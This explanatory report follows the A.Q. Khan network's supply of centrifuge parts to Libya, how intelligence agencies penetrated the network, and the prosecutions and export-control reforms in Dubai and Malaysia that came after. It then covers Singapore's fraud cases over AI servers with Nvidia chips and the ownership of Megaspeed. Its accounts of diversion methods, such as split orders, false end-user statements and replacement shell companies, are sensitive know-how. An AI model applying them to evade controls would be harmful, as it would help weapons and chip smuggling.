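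The South African case shows a limit to how much a split order can hide. A machinist can make a flange without knowing what it is for, but whoever designs the piping must know how many machines it connects, how they are arranged and what flows through them. Tradefin handled no centrifuges, but the people in charge of its work could work out more about the plant than anyone at SCOPE could. The network needed people who already knew the purpose of this work or would not ask about it, and it found them among Khan's old suppliers.

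### European suppliers and Machine Shop 1001

European companies supplied parts and the means of making them. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Friedrich Tinner had prepared some centrifuge components, including safety valves, and had bought materials made by several European companies. Tinner allegedly kept no stock and had the goods sent to Libya through Dubai. The Institute for Science and International Security writes that the network bought hundreds of tonnes of aluminium for components made in Switzerland and Malaysia.

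Libya also wanted to make parts itself. The network sold it a workshop, Machine Shop 1001, which the IAEA located at Janzour, on the same site as a state technical institute. Most of the workshop's Spanish and Italian machinery came through Dubai. The network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for almost all the parts, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

Albright and Hinderstein write that the workshop was meant to make replacements and additional centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000, but Tahir said it was meant to make components that Libya could not obtain abroad. If Tahir was right, the plant depended on the workshop from the start, and Libya would have had to make some of the hardest parts itself.

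Tahir named Peter Griffin as the middleman. Besides drawing up the plans, Griffin allegedly supplied a lathe in about 2001 or 2002, twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn how to operate it, and provided an Italian furnace. An ordinary machine-tool dealer might sell the same equipment and training to an ordinary engineering works. Libya told the IAEA that its staff had been trained in Europe and elsewhere in subjects including computerised machining and heat treatment. This is consistent with Tahir's account but does not show who arranged the courses.

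Griffin has issued a general denial of involvement in any weapons programme and has also defended the spread of nuclear weapons in principle, without addressing the lathe or the furnace in either case. Perkovich reproduces a passage in which Griffin recalled British customs investigators asking why he would help Pakistan get the bomb. Griffin said he told them that the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick" than if only a couple of people did.

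Tahir said that Lerch had tried and failed to get pipes for Machine Shop 1001 from South Africa, although Libya had already paid. This claim may really be about Tradefin, and Tahir or the Malaysian police may have attached the pipes to the wrong project. South Africa seems an odd place to get pipes for a workshop, and Lerch was involved in a large South African order for piping that Libya never received. The police published Tahir's claim about six months before investigators found that piping.

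In the table, the entries for Alguadis, Jireh, Tinner and Griffin depend mainly on Tahir.

| Supplier | Goods | Stated purpose | Role of Dubai | Did the supplier know? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCOPE, Malaysia | 14 kinds of aluminium part | Oil and gas equipment | Trading firms received the parts | Workers very probably not; managers disputed |
| Selim Alguadis, Turkey | Electrical cabinets, voltage regulators | None in the police report | Tahir sent the goods on from there | Unproven; reportedly an old contact of Khan's |
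| Gunas Jireh, Turkey | Aluminium castings, a dynamo | None in the police report | Stop on the way to Libya | Unproven |
| Friedrich Tinner, Switzerland | Valves, parts from European companies | None in the police report | Stop on the way to Libya | Alleged; family denied a role in Malaysia |
| Krisch and Tradefin, South Africa | Piping, feed and withdrawal systems | Water purification | Planning meeting in 1999 | Wisser admitted his part; Geiges at first denied knowing |
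| Peter Griffin, for Machine Shop 1001 | Plans, a lathe, a furnace | None in the police report | Most workshop equipment passed through | Alleged; he denies work on weapons |

### What the network gained and lost by splitting the order

Splitting the orders made the supply chain hard to stop, because no single document or cargo led automatically to the others. The network lost five containers of SCOPE's parts in the October 2003 seizure, but the Turkish container stayed on the ship. Alguadis's equipment reportedly followed two weeks later, and Tradefin's systems sat in South Africa for another eleven months.

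Splitting the orders also took a lot of management. Each workshop needed drawings, a cover story and somebody to supervise it, so Urs Tinner worked full time at SCOPE and Geiges went to Tradefin. Tahir and Khan met the Libyans in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai. Tahir described a loose network with no head or deputy head. He had a motive to say so, since others had called him the deputy. But if it was true, perhaps nobody was responsible for making sure all the pieces arrived.

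The number of centrifuges Libya could assemble depended on whichever part was scarcest relative to the number each machine needed. The seized cargo alone held casings for 2,208 centrifuges, but by December 2003 the network had delivered no maraging steel rotor tubes for this order and no bellows, the flexible joints between sections of the rotor. Without them, Libya could not complete any centrifuges from this order.

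Rotors had been hard to get before. According to the IAEA, the parts for 200 P1s that Libya got from Pakistan did not include rotors or magnets, so the network had to look elsewhere. In June 2004 the agency learned that a supplier in another country had shipped cylinders for P1 rotors, which fits the Bikar invoice for P1 rotor tubes. Those were aluminium, but the P2 needs a stronger metal that is harder to buy without attracting attention.

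The network may have hoped to make the P2 rotor tubes in South Africa. Wisser admitted to importing and exporting a flow-forming machine for the Libyan programme between November 2000 and December 2001. Such machines shape metal into thin-walled tubes, but the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction does not give this one's purpose or destination. If it was for rotors, the network still had none to deliver two years after the machine left. Machine Shop 1001 could have been the next attempt to make them. It is also possible that nothing had gone wrong. P2 parts had been arriving for only a year when Libya abandoned the programme, and the rotors may have been due last.

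The quality of the other parts is largely unknown because Libya had apparently not unpacked them. Libya said its staff had received no practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges. If a casing from Malaysia did not fit a motor from Turkey, Libya might not have noticed until it tried to assemble its first machine, and thousands more could have been on the way by then. Even one of the two sample P2 centrifuges from Pakistan lacked the coating that protects it from the corrosive gas.

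Libya was poorly equipped to correct such faults. It took about three years to successfully test a single P1 centrifuge, and by April 2002 it had not finished even a nine-machine cascade, according to the IAEA. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could still have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s, partly because the network had offered continuing technical help. That seems optimistic, since the network would have had to supply about 10,000 sets of rotor parts and had not yet shown it could do so.

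## How the network was exposed and what Dubai and Malaysia changed

American intelligence agencies had identified the BBC China and its cargo before Italian officials took five containers of centrifuge parts off the ship in October 2003. The presidential commission that reviewed the agencies' record on weapons programmes credits "a variety of innovative collection efforts" in *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of its 2005 report, but keeps the details secret. Nothing in the public record suggests that a refused export licence or an alert customs officer led anyone to the network.

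### How the agencies got inside

George Tenet, CIA director until 2004, wrote in his memoirs that, starting in the late 1990s, the agency gained access to the network through "a series of daring operations over several years", according to Arms Control Wonk (2008). By early 2000, intelligence had shown that Khan was discussing sales of nuclear technology to countries of concern, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. *Case Study* says that by 2000 the Americans knew centrifuge equipment was on its way to Libya. President Bush said that operatives tracked the travels of Khan and his senior associates, recorded their conversations and penetrated the network's operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

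Some of the information came from the Tinners, the Swiss family who made parts for the network. The journalist Ron Suskind wrote that the CIA had turned Urs Tinner, SCOPE's technical consultant, into an informant. In his account, which Arms Control Wonk (2006) summarises, the agency coordinated the seizure of the ship with Tinner's departure from Malaysia, when he took his personnel file and a hard disk of technical drawings. The Malaysian police thought he had taken these to hide his involvement. If Suskind is right, Tinner may also have been collecting evidence.

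When the Tinners started working for the CIA is unclear. Press reports put Urs's recruitment in about 2000 or 2001. His father, Friedrich, told a Swiss court in 2012 that he had made the first contact himself, and that a one-million-dollar contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, had formalised the arrangement on 18 June 2003. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Urs did not contradict him. An earlier date might have helped the family's plea for leniency, but it would have meant that the CIA had let its own informants supply Libya for two or three years. If Friedrich's date is correct, the Tinners cannot have been the agencies' first source, because the Americans had known about the Libyan shipments since 2000.

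The CIA also bought goods that the Tinners had made for Khan and could no longer sell him, including specialised valves. An invoice from one of the family's companies listed these valves at up to 2,000 Swiss francs each, including the electronic control. The order was for 1,500 valves, so it could have been worth three million francs, but nobody has disclosed what the CIA paid.

### Whether they waited too long

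The argument about waiting begins with Khan's years in the Netherlands. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had advised against arresting Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 (Chellaney, 2021, *Why the U.S. let Pakistan nuclear scientist AQ Khan off the hook*). Douglas Frantz, co-author of a book on the case, summed up the agency's 1975 advice as "Let him go; we'll watch him" in an interview carried by KERA News (2011). Khan had stolen designs by then but had not sold any, so the advice looks worse now than it would have at the time. The 1986 advice is harder to defend, because Khan had been enriching uranium for eight years and his associates made their offer to Iran the following year.

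The United States had other priorities in Pakistan. On 26 December 1979, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Carter that the United States would have to review its policy towards Pakistan and give it more guarantees, according to the Arms Control Association. American aid to the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan's intelligence service. The need for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan may well explain the advice of 1986, but it cannot explain the advice of 1975, which was given before the invasion.

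The dispute about the final years concerns a shorter delay, when intelligence was much better. SCOPE made all its parts for Libya after the Americans had learned that Libya was a customer. In 1999 American analysts had estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2007. Meanwhile Khan sold Libya plans for a warhead. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) reported that two Western weapons specialists who examined the hundreds of pages of drawings and notes called them an excellent starting point for a bomb-maker. It said the discovery raised new concerns about the consequences of Washington's "watch-and-wait policy".

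Defenders of the delay say it allowed the agencies to act against the whole network. Mike O'Brien, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in March 2004 that they had "identified it, monitored it, penetrated it, and finally took action against it" (Hansard, 2004). An early seizure might have stopped one cargo and warned everyone else. The 2003 seizure gave the American and British governments proof of Libya's enrichment programme, and the presidential commission considers this a critical factor in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes that December. According to The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*, former CIA officer James Lawler says Tenet also confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with evidence of Khan's sales.

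Most of this defence comes from people who ran the operation or whose governments did. The commission, which was more independent and saw secret material, also judged the work on Libya mostly a success. But it found that the 2007 date was unrealistic because analysts had confused buying parts with being able to use them.

Waiting from 2000 to 2003 to close the network seems to have done little harm in terms of hardware. Libya could not get its centrifuges working and then surrendered them. Iran had received its P1s in the mid-1990s, so closing the network in 2000 would not have taken them back. The spread of documents probably did more harm, because they are easy to copy and no one can be confident of recovering every copy. In July 2006 the Swiss justice ministry learned that the material police had seized from the Tinners included plans for nuclear weapons.

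### Sentences and time served

Albright and Rietz estimate that more than 50 people had key roles in the network, but courts convicted very few of them. The table relies mainly on Albright and Rietz's account. The Tinner brothers' sentences come from Swissinfo, and their days in custody come from the Southeast Missourian's *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*.

| Person | Legal outcome | Time in custody |
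| --- | --- | --- |
| A.Q. Khan, Pakistan | Pardoned in 2004 | Several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir, Malaysia | No charge | Four years, until 2008, under a security law |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Five and a half years (2008) | Two years, one of them in Switzerland awaiting extradition |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, South Africa | Terms of up to 18 years (2007 and 2008), largely suspended | Mostly house arrest |
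| Urs Tinner, Switzerland | 50 months (2012) | 1,536 days before trial |
| Marco Tinner, Switzerland | 41 months (2012) | 1,237 days before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner, Switzerland | Two years, suspended (2012) | About five months before trial |

(Albright and Rietz give Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, probably a slip for 3.4, since 1,237 days is close to 41 months.)

The two brothers had helped the CIA, but they spent longer in prison than anyone else who was convicted. Police in Germany arrested Urs in October 2004, and the Swiss courts later kept both brothers in custody because they feared the two would flee, perhaps with the CIA's help. By the time the brothers pleaded guilty, they had already served their sentences.

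The US State Department imposed sanctions in January 2009, more than five years after the seizure. They covered 13 people and three companies, including Khan, Tahir, Lerch, Wisser, Geiges and both Griffins, but not the Tinners. Because sanctions do not require a trial, the department could act against people whom no prosecutor had charged. But it could only restrict their business and freeze property within American reach, which would have had little effect on a retired engineer with no American customers.

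The reasons for the short terms differed by country. Pakistan pardoned Khan and never tried him. Malaysian police found no offence under Malaysian law. Prosecutors in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland had laws to apply, but their evidence was spread over several countries and some of it belonged to intelligence agencies. They settled for plea bargains, which produced convictions but lighter punishment.

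### The destroyed Swiss files

On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, secretly ordered the destruction of everything police had seized from the Tinners in order to avoid a trial. According to Albright and Rietz, the material came to about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

The cabinet said it wanted to keep the weapon plans out of the wrong hands. The parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence (GPDel) rejected this defence in *Fall Tinner* (2009). It found no concrete threat at the time, and noted that the cabinet had taken 16 months to consider the risk. Officials had also failed to separate the weapon plans from the other evidence. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a country entitled to hold them, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors, but the cabinet never discussed that option.

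The cabinet expected the destruction to end the prosecution, but the federal prosecutors went ahead. When the investigating magistrate asked the federal criminal police to help him recover copies, the head of the federal police office forbade them to help. But some copies had turned up in the prosecutors' office in December 2008, according to GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009*. Foreign governments and the IAEA also had copies.

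At the trial in September 2012, the judges reluctantly accepted the plea bargain. They feared a full trial might collapse, since the cabinet had destroyed so much evidence and the United States had given no legal assistance. The penalties were about a fifth of the maximum, and the court thought them too low, especially for Friedrich, whom it regarded as the ringleader. It refused to give the CIA work much weight in mitigation. The family would not say what they had done for the agency, and the judges suspected that they had helped mainly for money and to escape punishment. The court counted 25.6 million Swiss francs in receipts, 22.5 million of it from Tahir.

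### Dubai's export law

The UAE first acted against a single company, SMB, the computer firm linked to Tahir. In April 2004 the governor of its central bank announced that the country had closed SMB, frozen all its accounts and formed a committee to investigate, Dawn reported. The committee does not seem to have published any findings.

Dubai also joined two American port-security programmes, according to the Wisconsin Project. Under the first, which began operating there in March 2005, American customs officials helped screen containers bound for the United States. The second, which Dubai agreed to join that May, was designed to detect radioactive material. Neither would have been much use against Khan, because his containers were going to Libya and Iran, and aluminium casings are not radioactive.

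In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a new category in its export rules, Country Group C, for "destinations of diversion concern". The Wisconsin Project's *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007) urged the department to put the UAE among the first countries on the list. The group wanted the US to require licences for more goods going there and to check end users more often. It thought the listing might push the UAE to adopt its own controls.

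The UAE passed a law that August controlling exports and re-exports of military equipment, chemical and biological materials and dual-use goods. The Commerce Department never put any country on its list, and many years later Country Group C was still marked "reserved" in the regulations.

The timing suggests that the threat of a listing helped produce the law, and that the law then made the listing harder to justify. Washington may also have hesitated to penalise a country that hosted American troops. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 probably added to the pressure on the UAE, because it already obliged every state to control trade in goods for weapons of mass destruction.

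Enforcement was uneven at first. The committee meant to strengthen the law's implementation first met in May 2009, almost two years after the law passed, but Emirati officials had already stopped some cargoes by then. In 2008 they disrupted a re-export of 240 kilograms of zirconium and impounded specialised aluminium tubes from Malaysia and Iran-bound titanium sheets from China. They also impounded Chinese aluminium sheets suitable for ballistic missiles, a seizure that depended on American intelligence. In July 2009 they seized a North Korean military shipment bound for Iran.

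But prohibited goods kept getting through. Jirair Avanessian, an American exporter, sent Iran at least seven shipments of vacuum pump equipment through an Emirati free zone between December 2007 and November 2008, naming the UAE as the final destination. The equipment could be used in uranium enrichment. Two other men pleaded guilty in the United States to illegally sending Iran $12 million worth of computer equipment through Dubai freight companies between 2005 and 2012. An Iranian company used subsidiaries in Dubai to obtain more than $30 million in computer components between 2008 and 2012.

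American courts, not Emirati ones, heard nearly all the cases in the Wisconsin Project's chronology. The group relies heavily on American records, so it may have missed some Emirati prosecutions. Even so, the law evidently made Dubai riskier for traffickers but did not stop them from using it.

### Mayrow's buyers turn to Malaysia

An American indictment unsealed in September 2008 makes it possible to follow one group of buyers from Dubai to Malaysia. It accused 16 people and companies of obtaining American electronics for Iran. *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) reconstructs the orders from the charges, which no court had yet tested. The goods included microcontrollers and GPS units of a kind found in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Albright and colleagues consider Iran's purchases for its centrifuges similarly complex,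 though this case was not nuclear.

The Dubai side allegedly made or attempted 18 deals between January 2004 and the end of 2006. Most of the orders came from four companies that shared an address and the same two managers. The best known was Mayrow General Trading. Dividing the purchases among them made each company less conspicuous. Some orders went through European offices of the American suppliers. In one case, 120 programmable chips allegedly left California with an end-user statement naming Heliopolis in Egypt, and reached Iran within about seven weeks of the order.

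The United States reportedly learned about Mayrow in March 2005 and asked the UAE to stop it. The UAE resisted for two years before closing the company in March 2007. By then, Vast Solution, a Malaysian company allegedly run by an Iranian living in Malaysia, had begun to take over. The first of 13 alleged Malaysian deals dates from November 2006. Mayrow placed some of the early Malaysian orders but does not appear in the record after February 2007. Albright and colleagues conclude that the Malaysian operation gradually replaced the one in Dubai.

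The traffickers began their move four months before the UAE closed Mayrow and nine months before it had an export control law, so the law does not easily explain why they left. They more likely moved because they feared the coming closure or because the Commerce Department had sanctioned the core group in 2006, which would have made American suppliers wary of the old names. Dubai also stayed useful for a time, since another company there, Al-Faris, handled an order and payment for circuits that went to Vast Solution.

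Some of the false end users in Malaysia were respectable institutions. In March 2007 a manager at Toos Electronics in Iran allegedly used Vast Solution's name to order nine inclinometers, which measure tilt, from a New Jersey company. He told his Malaysian contact to name a university engineering department, or "any other company as end-user that you think is better". The New Jersey company shipped them in April.

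A second Malaysian order, for 12 more inclinometers, was recalled in May. In September the same Iranian company allegedly obtained four from the same supplier through a firm in Britain, this time naming the University of Manchester as the customer. Britain had much stricter export laws than Malaysia, so the buyers apparently cared more about having a believable new customer than about using a country with weak laws.

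### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

By 2009 Malaysia was under the kind of pressure Dubai had faced. According to Lieggi, the United States had charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases of American military technology passing through Malaysia since August 2008, and the US ambassador had publicly complained about the lack of political will there. Lieggi wrote in 2010 that Malaysian ports became noticeably more popular with traffickers after Dubai tightened its transshipment controls. Three years later she argued that technology matters more than geography in traffickers' choices. The two views are compatible if geography matters mainly for goods that are available almost anywhere.

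Malaysia had been slow to admit a problem. In its 2004 report to the United Nations on Resolution 1540, it said its export controls were primarily "based on economic reasons" and that it needed no assistance. It later accepted American and European help in drafting a law. Parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before Prime Minister Najib Razak went to a nuclear security summit in Washington.

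The act filled most of the gaps the police had described in 2004. It created a licensing system under a single official, the Strategic Trade Controller, and covered transshipment and brokers as well as exports. Offenders faced at least five years in prison. A broker like Tahir could therefore break Malaysian law by arranging a deal, even if the goods only passed through a Malaysian port.

Diplomats in Malaysia doubted that officials would use these powers. High-tech exports were vital to the economy, and many officials were reluctant to stop a shipment without clear proof that it was for weapons. Such proof is rarely available for dual-use goods, as Malaysia's nuclear experts had found with SCOPE's parts. Few prosecutions under the act appear to have become public. The government has kept adapting the controls, however, and in July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips.

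Mayrow's buyers moved to Malaysia, but many others in the Iranian trade stayed in Dubai or had never used the UAE or Malaysia. In Project Alpha's study of Iranian procurement, the UAE appeared more often than Malaysia.

### Replacement companies in the UAE

Pakistani buyers did not need to leave the UAE, because they could set up new companies there. In 2014 the US Commerce Department began adding private traders to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive American goods without a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* uses shipping records, company registers and website registrations to follow one group of traders through two such listings.

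The group's supplier in the UAE was Pegasus General Trading, which had been sending dual-use goods to the Islamabad company NESTACC since at least 2014. The two companies' customers included Khan Research Laboratories, the centrifuge laboratory that A.Q. Khan founded. The Commerce Department listed both companies in March 2020. It accused Pegasus of falsifying documents to hide end users and of giving officials misleading information during an end-use check.

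Odyssey General Trading received its Emirati business licence two months later. One of its shareholders was the registered manager of Pegasus. Odyssey first supplied NESTACC and then Genesis, a company in the same Islamabad building. It sent Genesis more than 80 shipments from April 2021 onwards. In February 2022 the department listed Odyssey too. A third UAE company, Taantu, was formed in March and made over 40 shipments to Genesis in the second half of that year, while Odyssey made three.

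The shared managers and addresses, along with the timing, are strong evidence that these companies are linked. The evidence on where the goods ended up is weaker. The Wisconsin Project says some may have gone to Pakistan's nuclear and missile organisations, but records of shipments to a trader in Islamabad cannot show whether they did. The Project also does not say whether any of the shipments broke the UAE's 2007 law.

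The listings caused some disruption. NESTACC lost its old supplier, although Pegasus went on shipping to it for about a year, and the traders had to register new companies and regain customers' trust under new names. But Taantu and Genesis were still not on the Entity List in June 2023. The Wisconsin Project recommends that the department identify the people behind the companies, since they are harder to replace than a trading name. This would probably have slowed the move from Pegasus to Odyssey, because the same manager appeared in both companies' records. It would work less well against a trader who registered the next company in someone else's name.

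## AI servers bought through companies in Singapore

Singapore played a small part in the Khan trade, through a dealer that sold aluminium to the Malaysian factory, but it plays a much larger one in the trade in AI chips. Companies based there have ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware for use in other countries, and in February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began investigating several of them. Prosecutors have since charged five people and six companies over servers from suppliers including Dell and Super Micro. Police are also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company that bought on a far bigger scale, but nobody has charged it. No authority has publicly established that servers in either case reached China.

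### Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Much of the early suspicion of Singapore came from Nvidia's billing figures. Nvidia billed 22 per cent of its third-quarter sales to Singapore, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. In January 2025 American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing where governments would not crack down on shipments to China. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that Singapore's share for the full financial year was 18 per cent, which made it Nvidia's second-biggest market after the United States.

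Singapore has far too few data centres to use that many chips. A senior official there said in February 2025 that chips shipped to the country made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*.

Both figures can be right, because a company may buy servers through an office in Singapore and have them sent straight from the factory to a data centre in Malaysia or Europe. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro also sell directly or through intermediaries, so several sales may separate the address on Nvidia's invoice from the server's final location. Many international companies have regional offices in Singapore, and a wide gap between sales billed to Singapore and deliveries there is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

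The 1 per cent figure is also a weak defence, because it probably leaves out the servers that police are investigating. The Standard describes it as the share of Nvidia's chips that physically came to Singapore for use in its data centres. Those servers passed through on their way to Malaysia and never entered the Singapore market.

Nvidia has since switched to sorting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. On that basis, the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for 98 per cent of revenue in the 2026 financial year. Singapore's large share no longer appears in the accounts, but this does not show whether the servers now travel by a different route.

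### From three defendants to eleven

On 26 February 2025 officers raided 22 locations across Singapore and arrested nine people, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Prosecutors charged three of them the next day: Alan Wei, chief executive of the cloud company Aperia; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life.

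The first charge sheets accused Wei and Woon of conspiring to deceive a supplier in 2024 by promising that the servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". Li allegedly claimed in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of other servers. At a bail hearing in March, prosecutors estimated that the fraud involved $250 million in Wei and Woon's case and about $140 million in Li's, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025). Prosecutors also said that Wei had received an eight-figure dividend from a company in the case and Woon a seven-figure bonus.

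On 3 March, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, told reporters that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips and might have gone on to another country. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

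Washington was looking into whether DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model had shaken American technology shares that January, had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Nvidia said it had no indication that DeepSeek had done so. Shanmugam said that Singapore's case was unrelated to the American inquiry and that no foreign government had asked for it. Many people had assumed that the case started with DeepSeek, and some later news reports still treat the American inquiry as its origin.

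Prosecutors charged no new defendants for more than a year, until 2 April 2026, when they charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with joining the alleged conspiracy against Dell. By then police had been investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

In July prosecutors widened the case again. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes an alleged fraud on the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly named one of three Aperia companies as the end user each time. Those three companies and Luxuriate Your Life were the first companies charged in the case.

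The July charges also allege that Li told Super Micro he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and said the company planned to keep the servers and rent them out. This was plausible because a leasing business needs many servers and doesn't need to explain what its customers will do with them.

Police also traced some of the money. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a bungalow worth about S$55 million, and an order now prevents its sale. His lawyer says the charges are mistaken, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026).

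The latest charges, brought on 13 November 2026, concern people who bought from Aperia. Shi Bingzhe sat on Superphi's board and was NJ Global Financial's chief operating officer. From May 2024 to February 2025, Aperia International sold these two companies 917 servers in 41 transactions, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*.

Prosecutors accuse Shi of consenting to the two companies' purchase of criminal proceeds, rather than of lying to a supplier. They argue that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, which makes the servers the proceeds of a crime, and that the two companies had reasonable grounds to believe this when they bought them. Buying such goods is an offence under Singapore's money-laundering law, so prosecutors can pursue the servers' next owner without proving where the servers went after that.

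| Accused | Position at the time | Charges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia | Fraud, money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia | Fraud, money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | Fraud, money laundering |
| Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Alleged false end users | Eight counts of fraud in total |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Two counts of fraud, one of fraudulent trading, two lesser counts |
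| Luxuriate Your Life | Alleged false end user | Two counts of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global | 41 counts of consenting to money laundering |
| Superphi, NJ Global Financial | Buyers of the 917 servers | 6 and 35 counts of money laundering |

If the charges are true, Aperia promised its suppliers that it would use the servers itself and then sold at least 917 of them. Police do not appear to have said where those servers are now.

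It is also unclear how many of the 917 servers were AI servers. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts their total value at more than $100 million and notes that the authorities do not claim that all of them held Nvidia chips. At $100 million, the average server would have cost about $109,000. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. Eight chips at that price would cost about $240,000, not counting the rest of the server. Unless the true total is well above $100 million, many of the servers probably held fewer than eight chips, cheaper ones or none.

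All these cases are still pending. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### Why Singapore charges fraud

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country has imposed on its own, such as the American limits on AI chips. A company that sends a restricted server from Singapore to China may therefore break American law without breaking any export rule in Singapore. Ministers have said they expect companies to take foreign controls into account, but prosecutors can only bring charges for offences under Singapore law.

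The offence in this case is fraud by false representation under section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Shanmugam explained fraud as a false statement that induces someone to do what they would not otherwise have done. The prosecution has to show that the accused lied to the supplier about the end user, but not that the servers ended up in China or even that they contained restricted chips.

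American law still has an indirect effect. Dell and Super Micro must comply with US export controls, so they have a reason to ask buyers who will use a server. A false answer given in Singapore can be a crime there. But if a supplier never asked, there would be no lie to prosecute, and a buyer who named a Chinese customer would not be committing this kind of fraud.

The meaning of "end user" could matter at trial. A cloud company that keeps its servers and rents out computing time can reasonably argue that it is their end user, even though customers run their own programs on them. Aperia would find it hard to make that argument about servers it sold outright to Superphi or NJ Global.

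In his first remarks, Shanmugam also mentioned declarations to Singapore's own agencies, including customs documents. The fraud charges since then concern statements to suppliers, so the prosecution needs the suppliers' evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the home affairs ministry complained on 12 November 2026 that Super Micro had given police only "limited cooperation". The ministry said police had repeatedly asked the US Department of Justice and the FBI for help with the company since September 2025 and had received little.

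Super Micro disputes this, saying it has voluntarily provided information and responded to every request from Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Neither side has published the correspondence. The ministry's complaint is still striking because Washington had wanted Singapore to do more about chip smuggling, but was allegedly slow to help with a prosecution.

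### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres abroad. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in several of them. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, calls Megaspeed the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025.

Megaspeed's ownership matters because the American licence requirement also covers Chinese-owned companies outside China. If Megaspeed was really Chinese-owned, its suppliers may have needed licences even for chips that went to Malaysia and stayed there.

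C4ADS found "a web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. An ultimate beneficial owner is the person who really controls or profits from a company, whatever name is on the shares. Even if those ties exist, the companies could have no Chinese parent, in which case the American rule would not apply on the basis of a Chinese parent.

The man publicly behind Megaspeed is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) traced his business interests through Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan but could not find him. The address of another of his companies, Monster Investment, was a co-working space where the receptionist had no record of the company. A year later he was speaking for Megaspeed as its chief executive. It is odd for someone whose company buys billions of dollars' worth of computers to have an office that is hard to find, though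 it is not an offence.

Other reports suggest that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, controls the company. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* calls her Megaspeed's controlling shareholder but names a Singapore company, Swiftdata, as its owner. Both could be true if Huang controls Swiftdata, but the public evidence does not establish whether she does.

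Her formal posts at Megaspeed do not reliably show her role there. She was a director only from March to November 2023, but American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her part in the company. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026).

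### The claim that 240,000 chips reached China

The most serious allegation comes from The Information, an American technology news site, which reported that about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion had reached China through Megaspeed. Reuters said it could not verify this, and Megaspeed denies illegally passing chips to Chinese customers.

The known imports alone cannot account for the alleged $7.5 billion, since Megaspeed reportedly imported only $4.6 billion in four years. Even if each chip cost only about $19,000, including its share of the server, 240,000 chips would have used up all of those imports and left Megaspeed with nothing to rent out. The Information may have used the higher prices that smuggled chips fetch in China, or counted goods that the trade data missed.

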